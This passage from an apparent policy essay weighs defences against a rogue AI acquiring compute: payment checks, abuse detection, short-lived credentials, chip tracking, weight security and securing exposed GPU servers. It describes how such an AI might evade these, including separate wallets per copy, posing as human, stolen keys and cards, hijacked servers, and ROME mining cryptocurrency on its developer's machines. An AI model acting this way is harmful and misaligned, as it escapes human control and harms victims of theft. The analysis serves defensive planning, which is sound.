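| Short-lived credentials | Stolen API keys and cloud accounts | Duration | Unit 42 recommends them; no published comparison of thefts before and after |
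| Providers' abuse detection | Paid, stolen API keys and cloud accounts | Amount and duration | A rate limit slowed the attacker in CrowdStrike's case after two minutes |
| Securing exposed GPU servers | Hijacked servers | Entry | Attackers took over hundreds of Ray clusters that users had left open |
| Botnet takedowns | Botnets | Duration | The FBI disabled a botnet of over 200,000 devices, but Emotet returned within a year |
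| Chip tracking | Bought or smuggled hardware | Entry, and duration if chips need regular authorization | Successful demonstrations, but no evidence from use against a rogue AI |
| Protection of model weights | Every route, for an AI whose weights are secret | Entry | No agent in the incidents described earlier is known to have run its own weights outside, but none is known to have tried |

Abuse detection is unusual because it can work on both paid and stolen accounts. A provider that recognizes a rogue AI's activity can cut it off without knowing whether the account is stolen. Detection is harder when a customer runs its own model on a rented GPU, because the provider may see only how busy the machine is and how much data it sends.

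Short-lived credentials limit a theft only if the thief can't get new ones. METR has shortened the life of its credentials since the theft. At the average rate of that theft, a one-hour key would have given the thief about $1,190 worth of use instead of $600,000. However, the thief had also set up lasting access to the researcher's server and might have collected each replacement key as it arrived. Even a one-hour key is worth stealing, because Unit 42 has seen criminals use stolen credentials within minutes.

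Unit 42 also recommends network boundaries, which make a stolen key useless outside the victim's network. An AI that hijacked a machine inside that network could still use the key, but it couldn't sell the key to a reseller or keep using it after moving to a machine outside the network.

Securing exposed servers is probably the most useful defense against an AI that spreads by hacking, because it removes the machines the AI needs. But the work falls to thousands of owners who may not know their servers are exposed. A government can give orders to ten large cloud companies much more easily than it can get every Ray user to close an open server.

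### Tracking chips and protecting weights

Chip tracking would mostly affect an AI that bought hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a licensing system in which sellers of high-end AI chips would have to identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Even exempt companies would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors could then check the chips in data centres against the records.

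The chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which answers with an identity that is hard to forge, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after two milliseconds, the signal spent at most one millisecond travelling each way:

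$$1 \text{ ms} \times 300 \text{ km/ms} = 300 \text{ km}$$

The chip must therefore be within 300 km of the server. Hendrycks and colleagues say several such measurements can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to tell whether it is in the right country. They also suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive new authorization.

A location check wouldn't detect a rogue AI on a rented or hijacked server, because the chip would be where its owner said it was. Regular authorization could be more useful, but someone would first have to find out which chips the AI was using. A system for high-end chips would also miss many of the gaming cards that can run smaller models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such features won't provide perfect security and can't replace export controls.

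The scale of smuggling gives some idea of how much chip tracking has to improve. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months. A researcher told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The larger shipments could supply a training cluster, while a handful of GPUs could keep a rogue AI running for years if someone hosted them.

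The US Congress may soon require some form of location tracking. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act wasn't yet law, and it is meant to keep chips from China rather than from rogue AIs.

Protecting weights works earlier than any other defense in the table. If an AI's weights never leave its developer, the AI can't run a copy of itself on a rented server, a hijacked one or a smuggled chip. Weights could get out through hacking, but Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about spies, employees pressured by foreign governments, and people who release weights because they believe everyone should have them.

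Weight security does nothing about open-weight models, and nobody can recall leaked weights. It also doesn't stop an AI from misusing its developer's own machines, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency. Weight security should take priority over payment controls for a closed model, but protection against an AI with open weights has to come entirely from the other defenses.

### What payment controls do besides refusing money

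Payment controls can be useful even if they don't stop a rogue AI from getting its first GPU. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes four roles that companies that rent out compute could play in AI regulation: keeping AI systems and infrastructure secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. Payment controls can help with at least the last three, and much of their value may come from the records.

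Denying compute altogether is the hardest job. Every seller the AI could find would have to refuse it, and the AI would have to be unable to steal enough. In the model, an AI that needs two GPUs fails to get them only when almost no compute is available without payment.

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels recommend research into two controls on the AI's side of the transaction, spending limits for agents and wallets that need a human's signature before they can pay. They describe an agent that meant to tip somebody $100 worth of cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. A spending limit might have prevented this. But a rogue AI that set up its own wallet could leave out both controls, so defenders would still need the exchange or the GPU seller to refuse to serve it.

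Limiting scale is easier because it doesn't require every small purchase to fail. A seller could let a new customer rent two GPUs with few questions and ask for more evidence before supplying 200. The AI could open accounts with many sellers, but each account would need a way to pay and would give somebody another chance to notice the AI. If sellers allowed each unverified customer ten GPUs, the AI in the model would need 950 accounts to rent 9,500 GPUs.

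A payment check can also raise an alarm. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks partly to identify and warn about risks. Spending alerts can warn that somebody has stolen a customer's access, but staff may overlook them among meaningless alerts. METR has worked to get rid of such noise since its key was stolen.

Alarms work less well when sellers are looking for a few rogue AIs among many honest customers. Suppose a million customers rent GPUs and ten of them are rogue AIs. A check that flags 90% of the rogue AIs and only 1% of the honest customers would flag nine AIs and about 10,000 honest customers. Investigators could use the check to decide whom to look at more closely, but a seller that closed every flagged account would lose about 1,100 honest customers for each AI it stopped.

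Even a payment that goes through leaves a trail. If a rogue AI had 50 copies on rented servers and paid for them from five wallets, each covering ten, investigators who found one copy and traced its wallet might find nine more. A copy on a hijacked server has no rental payment to trace, although its internet traffic might lead investigators to other copies. The payment trail is an advantage of keeping a rogue AI renting servers rather than hijacking them, and a reason not to refuse a suspicious payment immediately if investigators can watch where the money goes.

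The AI could reduce this risk by giving each copy its own wallet. Marino and Juels suggest adapting existing fraud-detection systems to look for transactions typical of AI agents. Nobody has shown that such systems can distinguish a rogue AI from the many agents that now make lawful payments.

Records also don't help if nobody looks at them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted NVIDIA chips through Amazon's cloud. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* says this was discovered only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The university had left public records, so a rogue AI behind a front company could be much harder to find.

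### What strict checks cost

Strict checks cost sellers proportionally more on small orders than on large ones. If each check costs $5, that is more than the price of the first two hours on an A100, but it hardly matters in a $13 million contract. Checks also take up customers' time. A company planning to rent thousands of GPUs can wait a week for approval, but a student who needs one GPU for an afternoon may go elsewhere.

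Identity checks also reduce customers' privacy. A seller that collects passports and bank details has to protect them, because thieves or a rogue AI could steal them and use them to pass identity checks at other companies. Some honest customers, such as researchers who fear their own government, also have good reasons to keep their work private. A seller could reduce the risk by having a bank confirm the customer's identity without passing on the documents, but this wouldn't help people without bank accounts.

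The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gives some idea of how demanding checks can become, although it concerns Chinese and other foreign companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says data centres and their suppliers may have to find out who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the compute. The law firm warns that existing contracts may not give companies the right to this information and advises them to plan for service interruptions and lost revenue.

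A check for rogue AIs would face the same problem with resellers. If a cloud company rents a thousand GPUs to a reseller that rents them out one at a time, the cloud company has verified its customer but doesn't know who is using the machines. Asking about the reseller's customers would solve this, but the cloud company would then be collecting personal information about people it has no contract with.

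Marino and Juels warn that excessive controls on cryptocurrency would lose the support of the people who run and use it. They recommend applying the controls only to AI agents. That would be fairer to human users, but sellers would have to know which customers were agents, and a rogue AI would have good reason to pose as a human.

### Where the demand goes

Strict checks may also send customers to sellers that don't have them. The best-documented example comes from export controls. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced chips as the United States tightened its limits on selling them to China. Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent them in data centres abroad. Companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to meet the demand.

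This is strong evidence that restricting one paid route pushed buyers to another. But Chinese companies had a lot of money, and the data centres serving them seemed to be obeying the law. A rogue AI would be a much smaller customer, and few investors would knowingly build a data centre for it. The greater danger is that honest customers who dislike checks would move to lenient sellers, which would keep those sellers in business and make the AI harder to spot among their customers.

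Restrictions can also encourage theft. According to Unit 42, high prices and regional limits on official services helped create the market for unofficial AI access, where many sellers rely on stolen keys. High prices alone might have created this market, so it isn't clear how much of the theft the regional limits caused.

If payment controls forced a rogue AI to steal compute instead of renting it, the AI would run a greater risk of being noticed, so defenders might gain something even if it replaced every GPU it had been renting. But the thefts would harm their victims and give the AI more practice at hacking.

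These costs are a reason to introduce the same rules on checks for many sellers at once, and to secure the easiest targets for theft before making small purchases much harder.

### The case for putting payment first

The best argument for starting with payment is that a rogue AI becomes much more dangerous as it grows, and large amounts of compute come from relatively few places. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most AI compute is in large data centres. Regulators can find the companies that run these centres, inspect their records and fine them, but they can't do the same with the owners of every badly protected server.

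Renting out chips also gives defenders more control than selling them does. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* compares controls on physical chips with controls on cloud access. A government can control who first buys a chip but has little control over who gets it afterwards. A cloud company can keep verifying its customers and cut off any that fail, so it could still stop a rogue AI that passed the first check.

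*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommends that the US government require identity checks for companies that provide AI compute, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, such a system has strong support from both parties, and both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed one. If sellers combined these checks with card screening, an AI that stole a company's card would also have to pose convincingly as that company.

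Under the new export rule, an exporter counts as knowing about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A similar rule for sales to rogue AIs would make it harder for sellers to accept payment without asking questions.

None of these proposals was written mainly to stop a rogue AI. The 2023 scheme is about the development of frontier models, and the export rule does not cover small customers. They are much better suited to stopping a rogue AI from training a successor than to stopping one that wants a few GPUs. In the model, closing the paid route removes 95% of the compute of an AI that needs 10,000 GPUs, and no defense against theft removes nearly as much.

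### The case for putting payment last

The opposing argument is that a small AI can run on two stolen GPUs, so making it harder to rent two GPUs will inconvenience many honest people and may not hinder the AI at all. Defenders might do more good by spending the same money on finding exposed GPU servers and warning their owners. That would also protect the owners from human criminals, who already steal compute, so the work would be worthwhile even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

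An AI skilled enough to escape and survive may also be able to get around payment controls. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that copies North Korea's methods, stealing money and cryptocurrency online, putting copies of itself in scattered data centers, and using the new funds for larger projects. Such an AI could afford to pay accomplices, set up companies, and accept high prices from sellers who ask no questions. Payment controls would work best against an AI that had little money and was bad at crime, which is also the kind that other defenses could most easily stop.

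The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* puts other defenses first. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, it proposes tracking chips, protecting weights, and building safeguards into AI systems and services. It treats upgrading chips to report their location as a fairly well-defined technical task, but lists validating customers' identities among messier problems with no lasting technical solution.

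The weakness of this argument is that fixing every exposed server would take years, and new ones would keep appearing. In the meantime, an AI with money could rent as much compute as sellers would allow. It could keep renting even after the servers were secure, so defenders can postpone payment controls, but they would eventually need them to limit how large a rogue AI can grow.

Treating large and small purchases separately resolves much of the disagreement. Checks on large orders should come early, alongside weight security and spend caps, because they affect few customers and cut off compute that an AI would find very hard to steal. Strict checks on people renting one or two GPUs should come last, because they would burden honest customers most and do little against a small rogue AI until GPUs become much harder to steal.
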